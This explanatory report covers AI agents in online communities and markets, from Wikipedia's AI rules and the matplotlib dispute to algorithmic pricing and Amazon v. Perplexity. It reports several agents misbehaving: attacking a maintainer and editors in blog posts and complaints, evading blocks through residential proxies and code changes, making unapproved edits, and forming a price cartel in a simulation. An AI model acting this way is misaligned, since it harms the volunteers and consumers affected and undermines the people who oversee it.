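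According to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, more than 40 editors took part in the decision. Press reports say only two opposed it. The participants were a tiny share of the people who edit Wikipedia, although the discussion was open and editors can propose changes at any time. Workload made the decision urgent. One editor told 404 Media (*Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*) that reports about LLMs were overwhelming volunteers.

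Administrators can quickly delete an article with clear signs of machine generation, but a high score from an AI detector is not enough. False positives are one reason for caution. In Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a detector flagged 178 of 3,078 articles by participants in the organisation's programmes, or about 6%. Suppose that 6% of new articles really are AI-written, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. Out of every 1,000 new articles, it would flag 54 of the AI-written articles and about nine of the others, so about one in seven flags would be wrong. Wiki Education's detector may do much better, since it flagged no student work from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But detectors can still misjudge text that has been reworded or that comes from a model they were not trained on.

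### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several more. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

The account soon disclosed that it was an agent, built with Anthropic's model Claude and running on OpenClaw. It also promised on its Wikipedia user page to take responsibility for the accuracy of its work. The disclosure was candid, but the promise was worth little. Wikipedia's bot policy makes a human operator responsible because someone with something to lose has to repair any damage.

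An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account. Neither editor needed a vote, because the rules already barred LLM-generated articles and let administrators block unapproved bots on sight.

Several days later, the editor who had blocked the account asked what its purpose was. The agent answered at length and gave the full name of its supposed operator, which nobody could confirm. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's real identity, so the disclosure created a new problem. The bot policy avoids this problem by having operators apply from their own accounts, so other editors know which account holder is responsible without needing a legal name.

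When an editor posted the string again, it no longer worked. The agent instead posted a complaint accusing the editor of harassment and of calling it a slur, and it lost access to its talk page. The editor then searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. So a person was probably following the dispute and had chosen to keep the agent running.

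The agent then blogged about the block, calling it fair but portraying the editors as hostile. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it wrote of its articles, "I chose them." Gizmodo reports that the agent's operator called the block an overreaction and said he "might have suggested" the blogging, so the protest may not have been entirely the agent's idea.

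Editors had been debating agents since mid-February, in a discussion that drew more than 140 comments. Some thought the existing rule against bot-like editing was sufficient. Others replied that the rule was meant for high speed and volume, while an agent can edit at a human pace. The March guideline avoids part of this difficulty by prohibiting the text no matter who adds it, so editors don't have to prove whether it came from an agent or from a person pasting from a chatbot.

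On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used *residential proxies*, connections that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. It stopped when they blocked it. TomWikiAssist was blocked after admitting what it was, and an agent that says nothing may last longer, which is a weakness in how communities treat disclosure. Wikipedia could reward honesty by offering to unblock agents that disclose what they are once their operators apply for approval.

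### Open-source software and the matplotlib dispute

Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose a change, called a *pull request*. A volunteer *maintainer* reviews it before it goes into the program. Many projects first run automated tests, which used to be a good way to catch careless work. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, Norman (2026), a maintainer of OpenStreetMap's website, checked whether stricter use of these tests would help and found that most AI pull requests pass them. Norman adds that written policies help only people willing to read them.

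An agent may never see a community's AI policy. In Bitcoin Core's September discussion *Add AI policy* (2026), one commenter suggested putting separate instructions where AI coding tools would find them. Other communities prefer to keep agents out. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that the volunteer-run chat network reaffirmed its ban on agent software that can "wander", citing trouble that earlier agents had caused.

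The best-known dispute concerned matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement. The task was labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for easy jobs that suit newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project required human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

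According to the post, which 404 Media quotes, Shambaugh rejected the code because of who wrote it, not because of any fault in it. The complaint has some merit, because users benefit from faster code whoever writes it. But a maintainer who reviews a beginner's first change is also training someone who may later share the work. An agent that takes an easy task leaves one fewer for beginners, and its operator may never return to the project.

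#### Who directed the agent

An anonymous person came forward as the agent's operator in mid-February. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post about this, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the operator's account. He called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. He ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between several AI models. He said he had not ordered the attack or read it before publication, and he apologised to Shambaugh.

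If this account is true, a person set up the agent and then barely supervised it. The account doesn't settle who had the idea for the attack, because the only witness is the operator, who is anonymous and has an obvious reason to deny that the idea was his. People had also posed as agents on Moltbook, the social network for agents, so a post in an agent's name is weak evidence that no human wrote it. But the operator's responsibility hardly depends on whose idea the attack was, because he gave the agent the means to publish under its own name and did not check what it published.

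Shambaugh gave up much of his privacy by going public, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society, and some press coverage then attributed AI-invented quotations to him. The agent's operator had a pull request rejected but stayed anonymous. Fewer volunteers will want to enforce a rule if doing so harms them more than breaking it harms the offender.

### Robots.txt and the cost of reading

Agents and crawlers can burden a community without posting anything. Well-behaved crawlers first read a site's robots.txt file and follow the requests in it, but the file can't stop crawlers that ignore it.

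Pattison and colleagues think most scrapers still respected robots.txt in 2026, but they report that some early AI agents, such as PerplexityBot, did not. Counting obedient crawlers can also overstate compliance. If 95 crawlers obey and make 1,000 requests a day each, while five disobey and make 100,000 each, the five make 84% of the requests.

Crawlers can cost a site more to serve than human readers. People tend to read popular pages, which a site can serve cheaply from stored copies. Crawlers request obscure pages too, so more of their requests reach the main data centres. According to 2025 slides from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, bots account for 65% of the most expensive traffic.

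In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that OpenAI agents had made millions of automated requests to its sites, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, adds that the agents also attempted unapproved edits, some apparently meant to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had used its sites to coordinate or to steal information. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI agents also took over a small German wiki, which the company confirmed only after a press report.

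Site owners have tried stronger measures. Cloudflare offers a free check called Turnstile, meant to stop automated visitors, though bot operators can try to evade it with residential proxies and programs that solve the tests. The head of product at X threatened to ban users who experimented with OpenClaw-style access, which would penalize the person rather than the agent. Large platforms can also sue over breaches of their terms, but volunteer forums can rarely afford to.

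Another approach is to charge AI companies for access. Tech Digest reports that the Wikimedia Foundation wants them to use Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service that supplies its content at scale without straining its servers. This makes sense for companies that want reliable data, but a company whose scraper can pass as a human has little reason to pay. The money goes to the foundation, so it covers servers more directly than it helps the volunteers who check edits.

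A rule needs a way to detect violations and a penalty that reaches someone who can change the agent's behaviour. Most community rules are weak on at least one of these.

| Rule | How volunteers or hosts detect a breach | Penalty | How an operator can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's bot approval | Public edit histories | Block the bot, hold its operator responsible | Never apply, and edit at human speed |
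| Wikipedia's ban on AI text | Style, false citations | Delete the text, block the account | Reword the text or open a new account |
| matplotlib's human-contributor rule | Clues in the account's profile | Close the pull request | Disguise the account |
| Robots.txt | Server records | Block the crawler's addresses | Use residential proxies |

Even an active community can fail to detect AI agents that are deployed secretly, as happened in the r/changemyview experiment. The foundation's demand that owners be able to identify agents easily is therefore reasonable, and AI companies can meet it with much less effort than volunteers need to track agents down.

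### The people who own the servers

A community's rules also depend on the owner of its servers. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation planned to show AI-generated summaries above articles to readers who had opted in. Editors objected and the foundation paused the experiment, according to Data Phoenix. The foundation needed the editors' goodwill, and they could in principle take a copy of Wikipedia's text elsewhere because it has a free licence.

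Reddit's moderators were in a weak position in June 2023, when they closed thousands of forums to protest new charges for access to the site's data. The company warned moderators that it could replace them if they kept the forums closed, and most reopened.

Media scholar Nathan Schneider uses the term *implicit feudalism* to describe how people in online communities, from big platforms to group chats, widely tolerate highly centralised control with little accountability. One cause is that running a server takes expertise, so power tends to go to the people who have it or can hire it.

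Schneider long favoured a remedy he calls *modular politics*. Ordinary software would hold a community's administrator powers and follow fixed rules. Members who wanted to be able to vote out an administrator could add a voting module and connect it to the power to remove administrators. The same votes would always produce the same result, whatever the person running the server preferred. But such systems proved hard to build, people found ways to exploit the exact wording of rules, and complicated modules gave power back to technical experts.

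In 2026 Schneider reluctantly changed his mind. His paper *Constitutional agents for online governance* proposes that members write a constitution in plain language and let an AI agent carry it out. He was influenced by Anthropic's use of a long, readable document, rather than mainly a list of commands, to guide Claude, and by OpenClaw agents, which had shown that they could manage technical systems from written instructions. If a forum voted to hold all posts by agents for review, its constitutional agent would find the right setting and turn it on. The constitution could also let a supermajority override the agent.

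This could help a small group that has no programmer. Schneider himself worries about bias in the models, and research by his colleagues suggests that AI may merely replace the work of governing with the work of managing bots. An agent that governs a forum would also be open to manipulation, because it would have to read whatever members wrote. TomWikiAssist stopped responding because someone posted a particular string of characters. It would be safer for ordinary software to count the votes that override the agent, so that nobody could write a post that made the agent ignore them.

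A constitutional agent could share authority more widely among a forum's members, but it would not reduce the host's power. The company that owned the servers could still remove the agent, and the company that supplied the model could still change how it behaved. Members need an enforceable promise from the host, or a practical way to move elsewhere, as much as better software.

### Who exclusion keeps out

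Rules against AI also affect people who need help to take part. Wikipedia's exceptions partly meet this need. A second-language writer can draft a paragraph herself and ask an LLM to suggest corrections to her English. But a disabled editor who can manage only brief notes is not allowed to have a model turn them into an article, even if she knows the subject well and checks every sentence.

Generous exceptions also cause problems. 404 Media reports that an organisation called OKA relied mostly on low-paid contractors and told them to translate articles by pasting them into popular LLMs. Editors found that AI translations had added false information. OKA instructed its contractors to review the results, but volunteers couldn't easily tell whether they had.

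Volunteers can also suspect the wrong people. Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing warns that humans use the same phrases, and someone writing in a second language may rely on stock expressions more than most. The clean-up guide therefore advises volunteers to talk to a suspected editor first, and to ask when they are unsure. This takes time, but it is much fairer than blocking someone for their writing style.

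The best reason to refuse a contribution is that nobody has taken responsibility for it. The disabled editor who checks each sentence has taken that responsibility, but TomWikiAssist's operator had not. Wikipedia's guideline is based instead on who wrote the words, because volunteers can often recognise AI prose but cannot see whether anyone checked it. This rule is defensible for people with too much to read, even though it will sometimes exclude good work.

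Wikipedia could reduce that loss by borrowing from its bot procedure. An editor could ask for wider permission to use AI, submit a few articles for volunteers to check against their sources, and keep the permission for as long as her work remained accurate. This would be milder than a complete ban, as proportional restriction requires. She would not have to disclose a disability, because the volunteers would judge her articles, not her reasons for using AI. The volunteers would need time for the initial checks, but an editor with a good record would need less checking afterwards.

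## Markets: agents that buy, sell and set prices

People in a market expect to lose to one another sometimes. A baker whose customers leave for better bread next door loses income, but his neighbour has not wronged him. He also gains from competition, because he can win customers back and the mills compete to sell him flour. This arrangement is much like Hansson's fair exchange of risks.

A seller who accepts losing sales to competitors has not accepted every way of losing them. *Deception* gives a buyer false beliefs about the goods. *Manipulation* gives everyone false beliefs about the market, as when a trader places large orders that he plans to cancel (spoofing). *Collusion* is an arrangement among sellers not to compete. All three defeat the reason for accepting such losses, which is that customers get to pick the better offer.

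Speed is harder to judge. When a shopping agent beat the woman to the concert tickets, the band and the venue gained nothing, since the same seats sold at the same price. But fans have always gained by being quick, so an agent breaks no rule by being fast, only by evading the rules of the sale. The American Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 forbids people to get round the technical measures that enforce limits on ticket purchases. An agent that quickly buys two tickets within the limit is therefore acting fairly, but opening fifty accounts to buy more is cheating.

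An advantage that comes from better information is usually fair. An agent that compares forty shops does what a diligent shopper would do with enough time. But a seller's agent that tricks a buyer's agent into revealing the buyer's spending limit has deceived the buyer.

A market can still work badly if businesses win customers through speed instead of quality. Microsoft researchers simulated a market for *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which agents bought services for customers from agents that represented businesses. The buying agents tended to take the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

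### Higher prices without an agreement

The best-known evidence on pricing software comes from German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in stations' behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also used each brand's general rate of adoption to help isolate the software's effect.

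Adopting the software raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by about 9% on average, but only where the station had competitors nearby. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software, but rose by about 28% when both did. The increase took roughly a year to appear, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. If the margin had been 8 cents a litre before the 28% increase, a driver filling a 50-litre tank would have paid about €1.12 more afterwards.

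The researchers inferred adoption from prices, so they probably misclassified some stations. The pattern is still hard to explain as better forecasting or lower costs, because those should also have helped stations with no rivals. It also did not require a secret agreement. Competition law mainly forbids agreements, and two programs that each learn to keep prices high may never make one, but the driver pays the same extra €1.12 whether or not they do.

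Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but prices settled well above the competitive level. Small changes in wording affected prices. For example, agents charged less when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually sells more. In their written plans, agents often stated an aim of avoiding price wars.

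*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) found that selling agents colluded more when they could message one another. Their tendency to collude also depended on the model and on pressure from a simulated boss.

In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported an explicit cartel among AI models running competing vending machines in a simulation. Each model was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its rivals proposing common prices, and congratulated itself when they agreed. The instruction encouraged bad behaviour, and Andon Labs saw signs that the model had identified the setting as a simulation. Still, a shop owner could easily give an agent a similar instruction without intending a cartel.

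In all these studies, the customers who would pay had no part in setting up the agents. Enforcing the law against price-fixing agreements would catch the vending-machine cartel, which left emails, but not the petrol stations. For cases like the petrol stations, an authority could require large sellers to keep their agents' instructions and test the agents against copies of themselves before use. If two copies reliably settle on high prices in a simulation, the seller can't later claim that the result was a surprise.

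### When one side has the better agent

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Project Deal*, an experiment in which Claude agents traded their users' real belongings. The 69 participants were Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to sell or buy. The agents then advertised the goods and haggled with one another without checking back with the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $21.50 each, and the employees then handed over the goods.

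Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and honoured the deals from only one run, in which everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the others, it assigned some people at random to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Opus agents closed more deals, sold items for roughly $2.70 more and bought them for about $2.45 less. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

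People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, rated their deals as just as fair as the others did. That matters more than the sums, which were small. Haggling has always rewarded skill, and someone who sells a bicycle to a better negotiator has no grounds for complaint if she can tell how skilled the other side is. She can ask a friend, take time to decide or walk away. The participants with Haiku had no reason to do any of this because they saw no sign that anything had gone wrong.

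The participants were colleagues at a company that sells the stronger model, and they traded small things. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found, in simulated bargaining over consumer products, that the weaker agent's user tended to lose money. Some of those agents exceeded their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals.

The losses could be much greater for a flat or a car. If a better agent gained the same eighth of the price on an $8,000 used car, the difference would be $1,000. A landlord with an excellent agent could gain a similar advantage over every tenant in the building. A marketplace could reduce this advantage by showing both sides recent prices for similar goods. This would help people with weak agents most, but it would also help people with no agent.

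### The flash crash and what followed

Financial markets met fast automated traders long before shops did. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to the joint report by the two federal market regulators, it happened roughly like this:

1. At 2:32 in the afternoon, during an already nervous day, an investment fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
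2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them again, often to one another.
3. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. Buyers withdrew, prices fell, and the fall spread from futures to shares.
5. At 2:45 the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and began to rise.

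In 14 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Meanwhile, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but people whose standing orders had sold their shares at terrible but less extreme prices had to accept those sales.

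This could have happened without any program breaking a rule, though deception may have contributed. Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London, later pleaded guilty to spoofing, including on that day, but how much he contributed is disputed.

Regulators responded with several kinds of control:

- *Registration.* Since 2017, people who design trading algorithms for American brokers have had to qualify and register as securities traders.
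- *Testing.* European rules in force since 2018 require firms to test their algorithms, tell regulators that they use them, and be able to cancel all their orders at once.
- *Limits.* American brokers must block orders that exceed a customer's credit or look like mistakes. Exchanges also refuse trades too far from a share's recent average price, usually 5% for large companies.
- *Halts.* If a share stays stuck at its limit for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. A 7% fall in the whole market stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day.

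The controls work imperfectly. In August 2012 a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital lost the firm about $460 million in 45 minutes, although the rule on blocking mistaken orders was already in force. In August 2015 nearly 1,300 trading pauses in one day made some funds harder to price. But in March 2020 the market-wide halt stopped trading on four days of panic, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time.

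Shopping agents could cause a smaller version of the same thing. If thousands of them read the same false report of a shortage, they could empty the shops of baby formula in an hour. A single marketplace can copy most of the financial controls, such as by capping orders per household and holding any price that doubles within a day. But nobody can halt sales across the whole web. An exchange can halt all its trading because every order passes through it and traders must follow its rules to be admitted.

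### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have also been fighting over admission. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label to Comet's traffic that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

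Amazon says in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of its software that evaded it within 24 hours (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). In October Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop "covertly" entering the store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued in November. Amazon called the conduct trespass by "code rather than a lockpick", while Perplexity called the legal threats bullying (Insurance Journal, 2025).

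Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The case therefore depended on what counts as unauthorised access to a computer. Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, which is similar to the delegation principle. The answer to what counts as unauthorised access has changed during the case.

| Date | What happened | Is the user's permission enough? |
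|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | A district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out | No, Amazon must agree too |
| 17 March | The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold | Not yet decided |
| 4 August | The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order | Probably yes under hacking law, for an agent that works like Comet's |
| 10 September | The Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's further bid | The August ruling stands |
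| 21 September | Amazon filed an amended complaint | No, according to Amazon, because of its contract with customers |

Search Engine Journal reported that the March order rejected the inherited-permissions argument, at least provisionally. Pattison and colleagues saw a double-permission requirement emerging from that order, but the August ruling removed the basis for that requirement.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the appeals court's reasoning. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots of the Amazon page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Only the browser communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, is the person accessing Amazon. The assistant could not be the intruder either, because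 the law applies to persons and the assistant is a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary shoppers.

The ruling is narrow. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacted the shop directly from its maker's servers, and Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such connections. Distinguishing agents by where they run is a sensible way to read a law about hacking, but it makes no difference to a rival buyer or a seller. The court said it was not creating a general regime for agents, and it left open other claims, such as those under tort law. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote saying that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

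So the user's permission is probably enough to keep Perplexity from being a hacker, but it does not oblige Amazon to serve her agent. In September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the ruling would stand. Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended heavily on how Comet works, so a different finding of fact could matter a good deal.

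#### The older precedent

*eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) involved trespass to chattels, an old remedy for interference with someone's movable property. Bidder's Edge copied auction listings to let people compare them in one place, and continued after eBay objected and tried to block it. Its crawler accounted for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, a small burden by itself. The judge was more concerned about what would happen if others followed, since forty crawlers of the same size would have generated traffic equal to about 60% of that daily total.

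That reasoning partly fits agents, since the burden comes from their number. But a single shopper's agent that loads a few pages barely burdens Amazon's servers. The claim would also be harder to win in California now that *Intel v. Hamidi* requires damage or impairment.

Ticket sales raise the same question of who is responsible. In the same comments on McCarthy, Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers grab scarce tickets. He asks whether, under the reasoning in *Perplexity*, Ticketmaster could now sue only the brokers. If so, a fan who lost out would depend on Ticketmaster pursuing hundreds of brokers instead of one software supplier.

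### Order, or the platform's own sales

On 20 September 2026 Amazon also began to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, saying that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) adds that Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

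A marketplace has good reasons to know which visitors are agents, because it must trace fraud, enforce purchase limits and deal with mistaken orders. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that site owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026), and the Medicare breach makes that argument hard to dismiss. Perplexity's refusal to label its agent is the weakest part of its case, because a person who sends a representative to a shop can normally be expected to say so.

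Amazon also has an advertising business to protect, which earns $68.6 billion and depends on people looking at its pages (PPC Land, *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*). An agent looking for the cheapest kettle has no reason to choose a sponsored one. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). One of Amazon's complaints about Muse, that agents bypass its personalised product pages, supports this reading, though many shoppers would regard bypassing those pages as a benefit.

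*Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the two companies were discussing an end to the block by late November, and that advertising and search had emerged as key issues. They may be discussing security too. But if Amazon admits Muse in return for a share of advertising, and Muse still handles passwords as it did before, security was not the main obstacle.

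A fairer test of a platform's motives is whether it applies the same rules to its own agents. Amazon's spokesperson said that apps that buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. In January 2026, however, small retailers complained that Amazon's purchasing agent, Buy for Me, had offered their products without asking. Amazon told them they could opt out. The spokesperson's principle is a good one, but following it would have required Amazon to ask first.

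Those retailers are an example of who is missing from the dispute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others supported Perplexity in one brief (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026), and civil liberties groups did so in another (ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). These groups argued well for internet users in general, but neither brief came from an association of shoppers or small sellers. Independent businesses make more than half of the sales in Amazon's store, and they could lose from either outcome. They keep paying for advertisements if agents are kept out, and their income may depend on how another company's model ranks their products if agents are let in. Being free to leave Amazon is a poor substitute for having a say, since a small seller who leaves loses most of her customers.

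Congress could decide for everyone whether a platform must admit a user's agent. But Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is still a draft that gives neither users nor platforms any rights yet, and a private deal between Amazon and Meta may set the pattern first. Any such law should also settle whether sellers may refuse agents and who pays a seller when an agent orders by mistake.

### Markets with a wall around them

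Some researchers would let agents trade in a partly separate economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define the *permeability* of such an economy as how freely money and goods pass between it and the human one. They warn that a highly permeable agent economy is emerging without anyone choosing it. In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, Donnat divides the boundary into six gates that a regulator could use: law, finance, digital services, the physical world, scarce resources such as energy and computing power, and the labour market. Each gate can be open, closed, or open only to agents with certain properties.

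An agent that only drafts orders for its user to approve might, for example, have access to every shop but no bank account. One that spends money by itself might need a spending limit, an insurer and a record of tests. Donnat argues that an agent's permissions must be set together, because a bank account is much riskier if the agent can also earn money and buy computing power. Considering permissions together is a better guide than a single scale from "supervised" to "autonomous". It is less clear who would control them, since each bank or platform gains customers by granting access to its own services.

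Keeping agents in a separate market protects outsiders only if its effects stay inside it. The 2010 crash began in a futures market used mostly by professionals, and it reached people whose savings were in shares. The German pricing programs responded to one another, but drivers paid the higher prices. An agents-only market in electricity or rented flats would also affect outsiders, because people have to live with the prices it produces. Separation would do more good during testing, with agents trading play money until they have shown that they neither collude nor rush to sell when prices fall.

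Everyone in *Project Deal* had the same $100, and the better agents still came out ahead. Equal starting budgets, which Tomašev and colleagues consider as a way to make an agent economy fairer, would not remove that advantage.

When a venue sells tickets through separate queues for agents and for people buying themselves, each group's chances depend on how many tickets the venue sets aside for it. Suppose 5,000 people each want one of 1,000 tickets, and 1,000 of them use agents. If the fastest buyers win, the agents could take every ticket. If the venue sets aside half the tickets for agents, their users have a 50% chance and everyone else has 12.5%. Setting aside 200 would give everybody a 20% chance, but the venue would have to know in advance how many people would use agents. A lottery would give everybody the same 20% chance without a separate queue, and faster agents would have no advantage,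 as long as the venue could reliably check that each entry belonged to a different person.
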